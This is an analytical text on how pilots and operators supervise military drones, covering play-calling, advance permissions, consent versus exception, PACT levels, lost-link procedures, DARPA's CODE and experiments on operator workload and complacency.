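In the 2025 flight, the pilot sent commands from a tablet in the cockpit. Lockheed Martin (2025), which builds the F-22, presents such simple controls as the way for a single-seat aircraft to command drones. The pilot has no second crew member to manage the drones, so entering commands takes attention away from flying and fighting. A tablet also lets engineers add and revise drone controls without rebuilding the instrument panel displays.

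The tablet needs a connection to the aircraft's computers and radios. TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission* reports that a module added to the F-22, the Government Reference Architecture Compute Environment (GRACE), provided part of this connection. GRACE makes it easier to install new software, including programs for directing drones. The two aircraft communicated using designs that the US government owns, so the Air Force need not go back to one supplier for every change.

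GRACE is for the fighter. The Air Force has a separate standard for the drones, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA). It fixes the interfaces between the mission software, which works out how to carry out a directive, and the aircraft's own systems, which fly the aircraft. The mission software sends a request for a turn or a sensor reading in the standard form, and the aircraft's systems carry it out. This lets companies that don't build aircraft write mission software, and it lets the Air Force replace that software while keeping the same aircraft.

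Military Times (2026) reported in February that Sidekick, a program from Collins Aerospace, had flown on the General Atomics YFQ-42A, the other type of CCA. The aircraft followed commands from an operator on the ground for more than four hours. *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen* (Novelly, 2026) reports that when the Air Force gave both companies production contracts in June, six other companies were to compete to develop the autonomy software.

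Programs that share a common interface can still behave differently. Suppose a pilot orders a drone to search an area, and one company's software flies it in a spiral while another's flies it in parallel lines. Both may be correct responses to an order sent in exactly the same form. But the pilot will expect the drone to be in a certain place after two minutes, and may have learned to expect this from the other program. To make mission software interchangeable, the Air Force will have to standardise what the important plays do or retrain pilots whenever the software changes.

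### What a flight with one drone leaves open

The October flight showed that a fighter pilot can command a CCA through its autonomy software, but it provides no evidence of how many CCAs one pilot could command. The pilot directed only one drone, so there was no need to decide which of several to attend to first while the others waited, and the software did not have to choose which aircraft should take a task.

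The pilot also has to fly the F-22. If that takes half of the pilot's time and each drone takes another sixth, as in the earlier example, one drone brings the total to 67%, just under the 70% above which operators' performance suffered in earlier studies. A second drone brings it to 83%. The half and the sixth are invented, and a pilot in combat may have far less than half of the time to spare. To get real figures, testers would have to measure how long the drone works acceptably between directives and how long each directive takes, with the pilot under realistic pressure.

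The combat tasks were also simulated. A drone that carries out a directive well on a test range has not yet been tested against an opponent who jams the radio or does something the designers did not expect.

In November 2026, CCAs flew in formation for the first time, using Shield AI's Hivemind software, and practised tactics against aircraft beyond visual range, as Stassis (2026) reports in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*. Formation flying tests how well the software coordinates the aircraft, but not how well one pilot can direct the group. Even if the drones coordinate perfectly, the pilot must still notice when the whole group is in the wrong place.

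*USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick, 2026) describes the Emerald Flag exercise as a new opportunity for the Air Force to test collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) with crewed aircraft. Aviation Week's *USAF Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest Test Yet* reports that four of the first CCAs are also taking part in their largest evaluations so far. The most useful result for play-calling would be a record of what the pilots missed while they were busy with other tasks.

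### From a sentence to a play

An operator who knows where an icon is can press it quickly, but a sentence can be quicker still and can include details for which the screen has no button. Language models, programs trained on large amounts of text, can turn the sentence into a command that a planner can process. The *HECTOR* system mentioned above does this for robot fleets. In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) also use language models to take instructions, but deliberately keep them out of the decision to act.

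In GURU, a language model translates the person's request into an internal language that gives every entry a type and a unit. A height of "100" is incomplete because it could mean feet or metres. Other programs, each trained for a narrow job, propose actions. A rules engine then checks every consequential action against hard limits and can veto it. The veto is absolute, so a route that crosses a forbidden area fails even if it saves time and fuel. Finally, a program that engineers have validated separately, such as a collision-avoidance algorithm, confirms or rejects the action. The person sets the aims and limits, approves consequential actions and can override the system.

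Grosvenor and colleagues report that the system coordinates simulated teams of 200 aircraft. This number describes the software's capacity, not how many aircraft one person can supervise by speaking. They treat the aircraft teams mainly as a test of whether their division of authority works in a new field, and regard their results in fluid dynamics and space operations as stronger evidence. When the system was used to control a program for displaying scientific data, added knowledge and specialised training raised its success rate from 55% to 75%. Controlling a display program is very different from directing aircraft, but a system that fails one time in four needs something to catch its mistakes.

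Their argument for keeping language models out of safety decisions rests partly on a 2024 analysis that found such models unreliable as planners. Models have improved a great deal since then, so this part of the argument is now weaker. The other part is that a model judging its own proposal has the same blind spots it had when making it. That remains true of much better models, and even an excellent one can misunderstand an ambiguous order, as people do.

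Hard limits catch dangerous actions, but they can miss a misunderstood order if the resulting action is safe. A fixed play library also helps catch these misunderstandings. If the language model may only choose a play from the library and fill in its blanks, many wrong translations become impossible or at least visible. The table compares the two checks for the order "Send a ground vehicle to the north fence and have an aircraft search around it".

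| Mistake in the translation | Hard limits | Fixed play library |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft's route crosses a no-fly zone. | Stop it | Does not stop it |
| The search has no location. | May let it through | Leaves a blank that the operator has to fill |
| The model adds an action that nobody asked for, such as following a passing car. | Let it through if it breaks no limit | Stops it, unless the chosen play allows it |
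| The vehicles go to the south fence. | Let it through | Lets it through |

Only the operator can catch the last mistake. The library makes this easier because a spoken order appears on the same screen as one given by hand, with a familiar icon and a mark on the map. The operator can quickly see if the mark is on the wrong side of the base.

Designers can also test the translation more thoroughly when the possible answers are known. For a library of 20 plays, they could collect 50 ways of asking for each and compare the model's 1,000 answers with the correct ones. They should also include requests that fit no play, to check that the model reports that none fits. A model that must always choose a play will pick the closest one, even if it fits badly.

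## Permission given in advance

A play starts only when the operator calls it. If a sensor on the base's north fence raises an alarm while the operator is busy with another vehicle, the search aircraft stays where it is until somebody notices the alarm. A pre-authorised action avoids this wait because a person has approved its conditions in advance, and the software starts it as soon as they are met.

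A play and a pre-authorised action may involve exactly the same vehicle behaviour, but the operator decides on them at different times. A search around a fence is a play if the operator calls it after an alarm. It is a pre-authorised action if the operator decided at the start of the shift that the software may launch it after any alarm from that fence. An operator who calls a play decides about one alarm, knowing the current weather and the guards' latest report. An operator who grants permission in advance has more time to think, but has to decide about alarms that have not happened yet and describe them well enough for software to recognise them.

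Launching without waiting for the operator can make the search much shorter. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, drones waited an average of 264 seconds when the operator had not noticed their problem. Suppose the fence alarm goes unnoticed for that long and the aircraft then needs two and a half minutes to reach the fence. An intruder walking at 1.5 metres per second will be 621 metres away by the time the aircraft arrives, so the aircraft has to search a 1,300-metre square, which takes 14 minutes. If the software launches the aircraft at once, it only has to search the 500-metre square from the earlier example, which takes two minutes.

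### What silence means

Management by consent and management by exception, levels 5 and 6 on the scale of automation, lie between calling every play and granting permission hours ahead. In both, the software proposes each action to the operator as it comes up. Under management by consent it then waits for approval, while under management by exception it goes ahead unless the operator vetoes the action in time.

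Consent and exception produce the same result if the operator answers every message in time. If no answer comes, the aircraft stays on the ground under consent, because silence counts as refusal, but takes off under exception, because silence counts as approval. Silence doesn't show whether the operator read the message and agreed with it, was dealing with another vehicle, or had left the room.

A small calculation helps with the choice. Let q be the share of the software's proposals that are right, M the harm done by leaving a right action undone, and W the harm done by a wrong action. Each time the operator fails to answer, consent costs q × M on average and exception costs (1 − q) × W. Exception is the better choice if

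q × M > (1 − q) × W

Suppose one fence alarm in ten is real, and missing an intruder is 100 times as bad as a wasted flight. If a wasted flight counts as 1, the expected harm is 0.1 × 100 = 10 from staying on the ground and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 from taking off, so the aircraft should take off unless the operator objects. Now suppose a weapon's targeting software is right nine times in ten, and a wrong strike is 100 times as bad as a missed one. The expected harm is 0.9 from holding fire and 10 from firing, so the software should wait for the operator's approval, even though it is right far more often than the fence sensor.

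How often the operator fails to answer affects how much is lost by choosing the worse arrangement, but not which arrangement is worse. The calculation assumes that operators are equally attentive under both arrangements, which is doubtful, since an operator who expects the software to act anyway has less reason to read the message.

Software can carry out a pre-authorised action without sending the operator a message at the time, because the operator has already consented to a whole class of cases. A designer can still add a veto period. The operator then has two chances to control the action, first when granting the permission and again when the software notifies the operator that it is about to use it.

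### The PACT scheme

A British scheme called PACT (Pilot Authorisation and Control of Tasks) lets a pilot choose, for each task, whether silence counts as permission. Taylor, Brown and Dickson, in *From Safety Net to Augmented Cognition*, describe it as part of the "Cognitive Cockpit", a Ministry of Defence project to help fast-jet pilots. PACT has three modes: the pilot commands a task, the computer assists with it, or the computer performs it automatically. The assisted mode has four levels, so PACT has six levels in all.

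| Level | Name | What the computer does | If the pilot does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Commanded | Nothing; the pilot performs the task | Nothing happens |
| 1 | At Call | Gives advice when the pilot asks for it | Nothing happens |
| 2 | Advisory | Gives advice without waiting for a request | Nothing happens |
| 3 | In Support | Gives advice and acts on it if the pilot authorises this | Nothing happens |
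| 4 | Direct Support | Announces an action and performs it unless the pilot revokes it | The computer acts |
| 5 | Automatic | Performs the task; the pilot can interrupt | The computer acts |

The names of the four assisted levels come from army terms for the support that one unit gives another, which military users already know. Level 3 is management by consent, in which the system acts only if the operator approves, and level 4 is management by exception, in which it acts unless the operator objects. The move from level 3 to level 4 is the only step in the table that changes whether the system acts when the operator does not respond.

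Taylor and colleagues call the arrangement "contractual autonomy", after a term that aircrews use in air defence. The pilot makes a contract with the automation for each task, or for a group of tasks such as a play. The contract limits what the computer may do, and the pilot keeps authority while delegating the work.

Pilots can set the levels before a flight, either as standing preferences or while planning the mission. During the flight they can change a level with buttons on the throttle and stick, a touch screen or a spoken command. The computer may also change a level by itself, but only under rules the pilot has agreed to.

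Taylor and colleagues illustrate such a rule with the release of chaff, a cloud of reflective strips that confuses enemy radar. The pilot sets the task to level 5, so the computer releases chaff without asking. Under certain conditions, for instance when less than 30% of the chaff remains, the level may drop to 4, 2 or 0, but not to 3 or 1. This is sensible because a needless release matters more when little chaff is left, and the pilot may then want to choose when to use it.

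The rule can also cause errors if the pilot misses a change of level. At level 5 the pilot can leave chaff to the computer. If the level drops to 2 and the pilot doesn't notice, the computer only recommends a release, but the pilot assumes it has already happened, and the aircraft flies on unprotected. The pilot agreed to the rule, perhaps hours earlier, but may not remember it with a missile approaching. Delegated authority therefore has to be explicit when it is used as well as when it is granted. The Cognitive Cockpit's task display was designed to meet this need. It listed pending, active and completed tasks, showed each task's current level and the levels it could change to, and let the pilot look up the conditions for each change.

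The project grew out of a harder problem, which is that pilots of fast jets sometimes lose consciousness in tight turns or lose their sense of which way is up. Engineers had proposed a "safety net" that would take control until the pilot recovered, but Taylor and colleagues write that overriding the pilot's authority "proved hard to sell". If the pilot gives permission in advance, the computer instead acts on the pilot's own earlier decision when it takes control.

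The difference between levels 3 and 4 matters most when the pilot does not respond. An unconscious pilot cannot authorise a recovery, so the aircraft hits the ground at level 3, but at level 4 it recovers because nobody revokes the action. Taylor and colleagues propose raising the level as the evidence of trouble grows. Collision avoidance would move from level 2 to level 3, with insistent warnings, if the pilot was flying towards the ground without noticing, and from level 3 to level 4 if the pilot was visibly struggling.

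The proposed steps are weakest when a disoriented pilot has not noticed the problem. Such a pilot shows no stress, and Taylor and colleagues expect the sensors on the pilot's body to provide little evidence, so the computer has to rely on the aircraft's height, attitude and path. At level 3 the computer also still needs an answer from the pilot, who may be concentrating on a map. Taylor and colleagues accept this because they prefer to keep a conscious pilot in control and regard full automation as risky in itself. The project demonstrated its support for rerouting and defence against threats in March 2001, but the disorientation cases were worked through only on a storyboard. Taylor and colleagues argue for the steps on design grounds and give no measurements of pilots to support them.

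### Working agreements

A PACT contract is one form of working agreement. Such an agreement records how the operator and the software divide the work, whose approval each part needs, and which circumstances change the division. The software follows the agreement, and the operator can read it to predict what the software will do.

Air traffic controllers have long used such documents. Two control centres with neighbouring airspace sign a letter of agreement that sets out who is responsible for which airspace and how they pass aircraft across the boundary. Los Angeles and Tijuana, for example, had one in 1990. Controllers on each side can then rely on what the other will do without negotiating over every flight.

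IMPACT, the US Air Force station from the fence example, applies the idea to the operator's workload. Its Task Manager can assign a task to the operator, an automated assistant or both jointly, and working agreements determine how much authority it has to do so. For fence alarms, an agreement might let the software acknowledge the alarm alone, require approval before it sends a vehicle, and leave the written report to the operator. The operator can reassign any task by hand. The design also includes an override that lets a person take full control of a task regardless of the agreement, because that person may have to answer for the result.

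Writing an agreement is useful even before anybody flies with it. Designers have to list the tasks and the possible ways of doing them, which they might otherwise skip, and can then compare different ways of dividing the work. An agreement is also easier to revise than a program. If the software proves reliable at choosing vehicles, the operator can move that step from consent to exception without changing the task.

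Some agreements let the software intervene in stages as a deadline approaches. It might alert the operator, then point to the problem, then propose a solution, and take over only when no time is left for a person to act. This keeps the operator involved for as long as possible. It also gives a tired operator a reason to wait, since the software will eventually do the job, and last-minute takeovers may then become routine.

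### Consent and exception on uncrewed boats

A mission usually contains both minor and serious decisions, so using one level of delegation for all of them works badly. *Designing by Degree*, a paper from the Dutch research organisation TNO, examines this problem for a naval surveillance mission with several uncrewed boats. It starts with two patterns that each apply one level to the whole mission. Under task delegation, the software proposes and ranks tasks, and the operator selects one. Under goal delegation, the operator sets goals, and the software creates tasks, starts the best one and informs the operator, who can intervene only after it has begun.

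Two naval experts tried an interface for each pattern in a scenario that went from low urgency to an acute threat. Neither pattern was better throughout. The researchers then designed a mixed pattern, which two other experts evaluated. Its software gathers and interprets information largely by itself, but the operator can call up the unfiltered data. The software also ranks possible actions, with reasons, and the operator can add other actions. Routine manoeuvres, such as keeping the boats out of each other's way, start automatically, but actions that affect safety or could escalate a confrontation need approval.

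The experts favoured this division, and it agrees with the calculation above, in which the harm of a wrong action matters as much as the software's accuracy. But four people are a very small sample, and the two who judged the mixed pattern had not judged the uniform ones. The researchers list confusion about who is in control as a likely disadvantage, and say they have not yet fully evaluated the pattern's supposed benefits.

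A more serious problem in the detailed design is that dangerous actions can run without human approval. They use a mode called "human-approved execution", but the software carries them out either after explicit approval or when a visible countdown expires. The mode combines consent with exception, although its name suggests only consent. Planners can also "hard-lock" a critical task to this mode before the mission, so that nobody can switch it to autonomous execution later. The lock does not stop the countdown, so a hard-locked action can still begin while the operator is looking at another boat. If an action could start a fight, the software should cancel it when the countdown expires without approval.

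### Lost link

All of these arrangements depend on a working radio link. When a drone loses that link, the operator can neither approve nor veto an action, so any permission must already be stored on board. Lost-link procedures are therefore the oldest and most common pre-authorised actions. FAA's *UAS Lost Link*, a notice from the US aviation regulator to air traffic controllers, defines them as "preprogrammed or predetermined mitigations" that keep the aircraft's operation safe. Losing the link triggers the permitted action, which may be to circle, fly home or land. If nobody can restore the link, the notice requires the flight to end.

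The link consists of an uplink, which carries commands to the drone, and a downlink, which carries its status back. Either can fail alone. If only the uplink fails, the operator can watch the drone follow its stored instructions but cannot change them. Commands may still get through when only the downlink fails, but the operator cannot see whether they have.

Pilots of other aircraft and air traffic controllers also need to know what a drone will do if it loses its link. George Mason University's *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology*, a project with the research organisation MITRE from about 2012, addressed the problem that manufacturers and operators all used different procedures. An air traffic controller could see that a drone had lost its link, because it transmits a special code, but could not easily predict where it would go. A common procedure would make its route predictable.

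However, a procedure that is too rigid can be dangerous. *Initial Assessment of LC2L Procedures*, a NASA study of lost links, requires procedures that work in a variety of situations without being over-prescriptive and that still land the aircraft safely if, for instance, the weather changes. It also points out that standard arrival routes at busy airports usually do not connect directly to a published landing approach. A controller normally guides the pilot from one to the other by radio, so a drone that has lost its link needs a stored route between them.

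A US Air Force accident shows how a permission given in advance can fail even when its contents look simple. On 21 August 2017, an MQ-1 Predator flying from Incirlik in Turkey lost its satellite link, which should have triggered its emergency mission, the plan stored for this event. According to Air Force Times' *That second Predator crash in four days back in 2017* (2019), the aircraft never attempted the mission and crashed in the south-east of the country.

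The other aircraft, an MQ-9 Reaper, did follow its instructions, but they were out of date. Air Force Times' *Air Force investigation finds Reaper crashed after signal lost* (2018) reports that a second Reaper, transmitting at high power on the ground, interfered with the signal. The crew lost the downlink, and the updated emergency mission they had tried to send never reached the aircraft. About a minute later they followed the usual procedure and cut the uplink. The Reaper flew away from the airfield along the old waypoints. It did not have enough fuel to complete them and return, and it crashed after two hours and 13 minutes.

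The crew had changed the permission on the ground, but the aircraft still held the earlier version. An operator cannot treat a change as made until the vehicle confirms it, which it cannot do without a downlink. The version already on board therefore has to be safe to fly at every stage of the mission. The Reaper might also have been saved if its onboard software had compared the remaining fuel with the remaining waypoints before starting the emergency mission.

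### Continuing a mission without contact

A drone that flies home after losing its link gives up its mission, so an enemy could stop a whole fleet just by jamming its radios. DARPA's CODE programme (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment) addressed this by giving a team of aircraft permission to continue the mission after losing the link.

CODE was a system of management by consent while the communications link worked. DARPA's *CODE* describes a plan in which the aircraft would continually assess their own condition and surroundings and recommend joint actions. One supervisor would approve or reject these, so the aircraft would wait for an answer before acting on them. If the link failed, the aircraft would continue towards the objectives the supervisor had already set, without waiting for an answer.

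DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) describes tests of advance permission in the Arizona desert. Up to six real and 24 virtual aircraft received objectives from a human commander, then navigated, searched for targets and carried out simulated attacks against a simulated air defence system. For long periods they had no radio contact or GPS. They faced both planned targets and targets that appeared during the mission. DARPA reports that the aircraft "retained mission plan intent" without live human direction.

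The final demonstration followed in February 2019 with six real RQ-23 Tigersharks and up to 14 virtual aircraft. DARPA (2019) reported that the aircraft achieved their objectives in four runs while the test team introduced virtual targets, threats and countermeasures to make the mission harder. When they lost contact, the CODE aircraft shared information with one another and adapted, whereas earlier systems would have reverted to their last programmed mission. An adviser from the Air Force Research Laboratory described the concept as "play-based tactics", so the permission covered a set of plays rather than one fixed route.

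The trials showed that a team of aircraft can keep working together without an operator. They provide less evidence of how well the aircraft followed the commander's intent, because DARPA's accounts give no count of wrong targets or of decisions the commander would have rejected. The Tigersharks also had about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft for which DARPA intended the software. The software would have about a tenth as much time to resolve a doubtful case on a jet flying ten times as fast.

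The permission was also much wider than an ordinary lost-link procedure. An operator who allows a drone to fly home knows the route and can check it, whereas a commander who allows a team to deal with new targets approves actions against things nobody has yet seen. DARPA's plan was for aircraft to engage targets "under established rules of engagement", which are the military's orders on when force is permissible. These rules often call for judgement about what a target is and who is near it. Once contact is lost, the person who would make that judgement can no longer do so, and nobody can withdraw the permission, so only limits stored on board can end it. Under a proposed document called the advance control directive, commanders would set out in writing, before deployment, what an autonomous system may do later.

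### A permission for the fence alarm

A usable permission needs more than a trigger and an action. The operator at the base might grant this one at 22:00:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A sensor on the north fence raises an alarm. The alarm is no more than 15 seconds old, and nobody has booked maintenance work at the fence. |
| Permitted action | Send one aircraft to search a square of 500 metres around the sensor and transmit the pictures. Alert the operator at launch. |
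| Limits | Use only an aircraft that can arrive within two and a half minutes and has enough fuel to search and return. Stay above 100 metres and outside no-fly zones. Do not follow anyone out of the square. |
| Expiry | 06:00, the end of the operator's shift or the third search, whichever comes first. |
| Withdrawal | The operator presses a button. No new search starts, and an aircraft already searching returns to its holding point. An aircraft that has had no contact for 30 seconds does the same. |

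The 15-second limit follows from the size of the square, whose nearest edge is 250 metres from the sensor. After a 15-second delay and two and a half minutes of flight, an intruder has had 165 seconds to walk just under 248 metres. To accept older alarms, the operator needs a larger square. The software can check the other limits too. A runtime monitor, a separate mechanism that can block or replace an action, can enforce the height limit and the no-fly zones if the main software makes an error.

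The last line of the table deals with the Reaper's problem. A button on the ground doesn't work without a link to the aircraft, so the permission has to end automatically when contact is lost. This does little harm to a search near the base. CODE's designers instead let permission continue after contact was lost, because aircraft that stopped whenever the enemy jammed them would have been useless for their purpose.

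**An outdated trigger.** Suppose a radio fault delays the alarm by ten minutes. Without the 15-second condition, the aircraft would take off and search its square when the intruder was more than a kilometre away. It would find nobody, and the operator might conclude that nobody had got in, which is worse than not searching. With the condition, the software does not launch the aircraft. It should still pass the late alarm to the operator, who can call a play with a larger search area.

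A permission can be out of date even when the alarm that triggers it is fresh. At 01:00, after an incident elsewhere, guards begin to patrol the north fence on foot and set off the sensor. The permission excludes only maintenance work, because the operator did not think of patrols when giving it at 22:00. Every condition is met, although the reason for the permission has gone. Checking the age of the data cannot detect this. The limit of three searches prevents the aircraft from responding to guards all night, and a second useless launch is a good reason for the operator to review the permission.

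Permissions given in advance can conflict. For example, an operator has allowed the software to send an aircraft to search when an alarm comes in, and to land every aircraft when gusts exceed 15 metres per second. An alarm then comes in while the wind is gusting at 17. The software acts whenever a trigger occurs, so each permission works like an order, and one aircraft cannot search and land at the same time. If the permissions only allowed these actions without triggering them, they would not conflict, since somebody may have permission both to stay and to leave.

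Permissions can conflict hours after the operator granted them, when nobody is watching, so they have to be ranked beforehand, for example by putting landing before searching. Two plays can also compete for an aircraft, but the operator is at the screen when calling the second one and can resolve the conflict then. Ranking two permissions is easy, but ranking many is laborious because 20 permissions form 190 pairs and 40 form 780. Software can pick out the pairs that could ever need the same aircraft, but a person has to rank them. If the operator has missed a pair, the software can withhold both actions and request a decision. This works for an aircraft on the ground, but one already in the air needs a default action to carry out while it waits.

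An operator may forget a permission granted hours earlier. Suppose that at 22:00 the operator authorises an aircraft to search if the north fence alarm goes off. When the aircraft takes off at 03:40, the operator has dealt with dozens of other things and has no idea why it launched. It could be a fault or a colleague's play. The operator may cancel a valid search or lose a minute finding out. With an alert that reads "Searching: north fence alarm, permission granted by you at 22:00", the operator would know immediately. Such an alert is even more useful to a new operator who has taken over, although the permission should already have lapsed with the old shift.

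The opposite mistake is easier to overlook. An operator who remembers the permission but not its expiry may leave the fourth alarm of the night to software that no longer has authority to respond. No vehicle moves, but the operator assumes a search is under way. The software should therefore alert the operator when a permission ends as well as when it acts on one, and should display a list of the permissions still in force. An operator can take in five permissions at a glance, but probably not 50.

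## What experiments show about performance and attention

Researchers test whether plays save the operator's attention by giving people the same mission with and without plays. Some of the first evidence came from RoboFlag, a game of capture the flag between two teams of simulated robots. *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) reports three experiments in which each person supervised up to eight robots against an equal number of opponents. Depending on the experiment, people could use a simple form of Playbook to call plays, set waypoints by hand or do both.

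In the first experiment, where the opposing team attacked or defended unpredictably, the delegation interface raised the share of successful missions and made missions shorter. In the second, people did best when they could use both plays and manual control. They also rated their workload slightly higher, perhaps because they had to decide which method to use.

The third experiment compared eight interfaces. Some allowed only detailed orders, others allowed more abstract ones, and some let a person assign a play to several robots at once. The flexible interfaces gave better results with four robots but not with eight.

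A likely reason is that choosing between methods takes time. In the earlier fan-out example, each vehicle took up a sixth of the operator's time. Four such vehicles leave a third of it free for choosing how to give each order, while eight need more time than the operator has. The result suggests that a busy operator gains little from having many ways to give the same order. It does not show that plays are useless for large teams, because the experiment compared flexible interfaces with restricted ones.

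### Plays against manual control

Fern, Draper and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control*, measured which parts of a mission improve when operators use plays. They recruited six pairs of young men who already knew each other and played video games at least ten hours a week. None had flown a drone or served in the military. The partners in each pair worked in neighbouring areas, a dense city and a suburban road, and could transfer simulated drones to each other. Each participant worked with three drones in some missions and five in others.

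The participants' most important task was to attack high-value targets. They also had to follow military vehicles, mark civilian ones and answer chat messages. They did these tasks entirely by hand, by hand with camera aids, or with plays. One of the camera aids made two drones circle and watch the same point. The plays controlled the drones and their cameras together. When a participant called the attack play, the software pointed the assigned drones' cameras at the target and put a laser and a weapon on standby, but the participant still had to fire.

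| Measure | By hand | Camera aids | Plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in attacking high-value targets | 56% | 32% | 60% |
| Time to attack in the city | 65 s | 32 s | 33 s |
| Accuracy in marking civilian vehicles | 58% | 60% | 66% |
| Chat messages answered | 64% | 54% | 55% |
| Time to answer a chat message | 28 s | 32 s | 24 s |
| Overall score | 62% | 48% | 66% |

The overall scores for plays and manual control are close enough that the difference could be due to chance. The clearest gain was in speed, which the score did not measure. Plays halved the time needed for an attack in the city but made no significant difference on the road. An attack required two drones, and in the city the participant had to find the same vehicle again with the second drone, among tall buildings and other traffic. The play automated this step. On the road, the step was easy to do by hand, so there was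 less time to save.

Plays may also have drawn participants' attention away from other tasks. Each mission included six chat messages, and participants answered 3.9 of them on average when working by hand but only 3.3 with plays. Fern and colleagues suspect "tunnelling", in which a person concentrates on one thing and misses others, but they also suggest that participants may have lacked practice with the new controls. When participants did answer, they answered faster with plays, which makes it less likely that plays left them less time.

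The camera aids produced the lowest overall score, although participants rated them about as easy to use as the plays. A general-purpose aid leaves the user to work out when it would help, whereas the plays matched the tasks so closely that participants could see at once what each was for. The match was close because the experimenters chose both the tasks and the plays, and Fern and colleagues warn that a small set of plays is unlikely to suit a mission whose tasks change often. The experiment therefore gives a good estimate of how much a well-fitting play helps, but it does not show what happens when an operator calls a poor one because it is the only one available. That operator can lose time trying to make the play work, and then more time doing the job by hand with little recent practice.

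Participants scored 62% with five drones and 55% with three. The extra drones helped with marking vehicles, and probably with chat, but made no significant difference to the two most important tasks. Earlier studies that Fern and colleagues cite had found that one person cannot make full use of three or more drones. These findings are compatible, because a drone that is idle half the time still contributes.

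### IMPACT with twelve vehicles

The US Air Force station IMPACT, where an operator calls plays to defend a base, has more vehicles and a wider range of tasks. In *Interface Design for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Heterogeneous Unmanned Vehicles* (Behymer, 2017), eight people used twelve simulated vehicles to respond to incoming tasks. The experiment tested two interfaces, IMPACT's and a baseline, each at two levels of mission complexity. Each person completed four one-hour trials.

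The eight participants performed better with IMPACT's interface and preferred it. Each of them used both interfaces, so the difference cannot come from having more capable people in one group, which is a real danger with so few participants. But Behymer compared two whole interfaces, so the better performance could come from IMPACT's displays, its plays or both. The displays drew on interviews and task analyses with base-defence experts and vehicle operators, and were designed to support both quick routine actions and careful reasoning about unfamiliar problems. An experiment to test plays alone would have to keep the screen the same and remove only the play menu.

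### Fighter pilots and team tasks

*Experimental evaluation of tasking and teaming design patterns for human delegation* (Heilemann, Lindner and Schulte, 2021) came closer to isolating the effect of the software. Eight experienced German Air Force pilots sat in a jet simulator and led a team of armed drones, typically three. They had to scout and attack targets while hostile air-defence sites appeared without warning. The pilots arranged the drones' tasks on a timeline by hand in two missions, while in two similar missions a planner program fitted each new task into the timeline and adjusted the others.

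With the planner, a pilot could choose how much to decide:

| The pilot gives the task to | The planner still decides |
|---|---|
| The team | Which aircraft does it, and when |
| A particular drone | Where it fits in that drone's list of tasks |
| A position in one drone's list | The exact timing |
| A drone at a fixed time | How to adjust the other tasks |

Delegating a task was on average only 0.9 seconds faster with the planner, but Heilemann and colleagues calculated this after removing all cases that took longer than 20 seconds, most of which came from manual planning. Many of the slow cases involved tasks that depended on one another. If a scouting flight starts late, for example, the attack that relies on its pictures has to be rescheduled too. A pilot planning by hand must notice this and shift both tasks. The planner does it automatically, so with it such cases took hardly any longer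 than others.

The pilots made three errors when planning by hand and two when using the planner. Finding and correcting an error took about 180 seconds by hand, long enough for a jet at 250 metres per second to fly 45 kilometres, but only about 20 seconds with the planner, which flagged the conflict. Five errors are too few for a statistical test, but the planner's warnings are a convincing explanation for the difference, because people have trouble noticing a mistake they have just made.

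Pilots could also order a team task, which works much like a play in that the planner divides it into separate jobs and assigns them. They used team tasks in 81% of the situations that called for several aircraft, which saved an average of 9.5 seconds over assigning each job separately. When they had only one job to assign, most preferred to choose the drone and the job's position in its list themselves. Heilemann and colleagues infer that the pilots had time to spare, since an overloaded pilot would have left these choices to the planner.

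The team tasks produced 105 separate jobs, and pilots moved only nine of them to another aircraft. The planner had given all nine to the pilot's own fighter. Heilemann and colleagues conclude that pilots can spot and correct the planner's wrong decisions. This is weak evidence for that conclusion, because a pilot can hardly overlook an order to attack a target personally but could easily overlook that the planner has sent the wrong drone.

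Each pilot then flew six complete missions of increasing difficulty. In some, the team included a swarm, a large group of simple drones that the pilot directed as if it were one vehicle. Delegating and monitoring took about the same effort with a swarm as without one, and no pilot felt overwhelmed in any mission. With only eight pilots, this is limited evidence that others would cope. Even if three in ten pilots would be overwhelmed by the job, a group of eight would include none of them about one time in 17.

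The simulator also made flying easy by automating much of the work with the radar and the aircraft's systems, and the pilots used the autopilot more than 70% of the time. Heilemann and colleagues expect future fighters to be like this, and consider directing drones from the simulator about as demanding as directing them from a ground station. The results may not carry over to a pilot who still has to do most of the flying. Even in these conditions, Heilemann and colleagues concluded that delegation may take too long in a critical moment, and that the software may then have to help plan without being asked.

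### Software that does not wait for orders

In the experiments described so far, people told the software when to begin. *Towards safe collaboration between autonomous pilots and human crews* (Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues, 2024) tested software that acts on its own initiative, though with only one aircraft. An operator who was not a pilot worked with an automated pilot on a simulated surveillance flight over the sea, where some ships could damage the aircraft. One version followed its waypoints, so the operator had to intervene to keep it from flying over a hostile ship. The other avoided the ships by itself, using a mathematical limit on its movements to stay out of danger zones.

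The aircraft took less damage when the software avoided the ships by itself. This supports pre-authorising protective actions, which an operator would approve almost every time and may be too busy to order. But avoiding a known danger is an easy case, and the result does not show that software should also start searches or attacks by itself, where a mistake would be more serious and people may disagree about what is right.

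German experiments with more ambitious software had less encouraging results. Heilemann and colleagues describe earlier work at their institute in which a pilot gave a complex task to a team of drones, which negotiated among themselves how to divide it. The pilots became complacent, lost awareness of the situation and lost some of their control over it. In another experiment, four drones pursued the mission autonomously alongside the pilot, who found their combined behaviour hard to understand. The later system therefore put a single planner next to the pilot and displayed every task on a timeline.

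The software in these experiments was harder to predict than the ship-avoiding autopilot. An operator who sees an aircraft turn away from a hostile ship knows why. But when four drones change course after exchanging messages the pilot never sees, the pilot cannot tell what the team will do next, even if each turn is sensible.

### Complacency

In the six complete missions, the German pilots trusted the drones so much that they kept their monitoring to a minimum. Heilemann and colleagues count this trust as a success. It saved attention and nothing went badly wrong, but the experimenters had not yet built failures into the planner or the drones, which they name as a task for future studies. Until such failures are tested, the minimal monitoring could reflect either well-founded trust or complacency.

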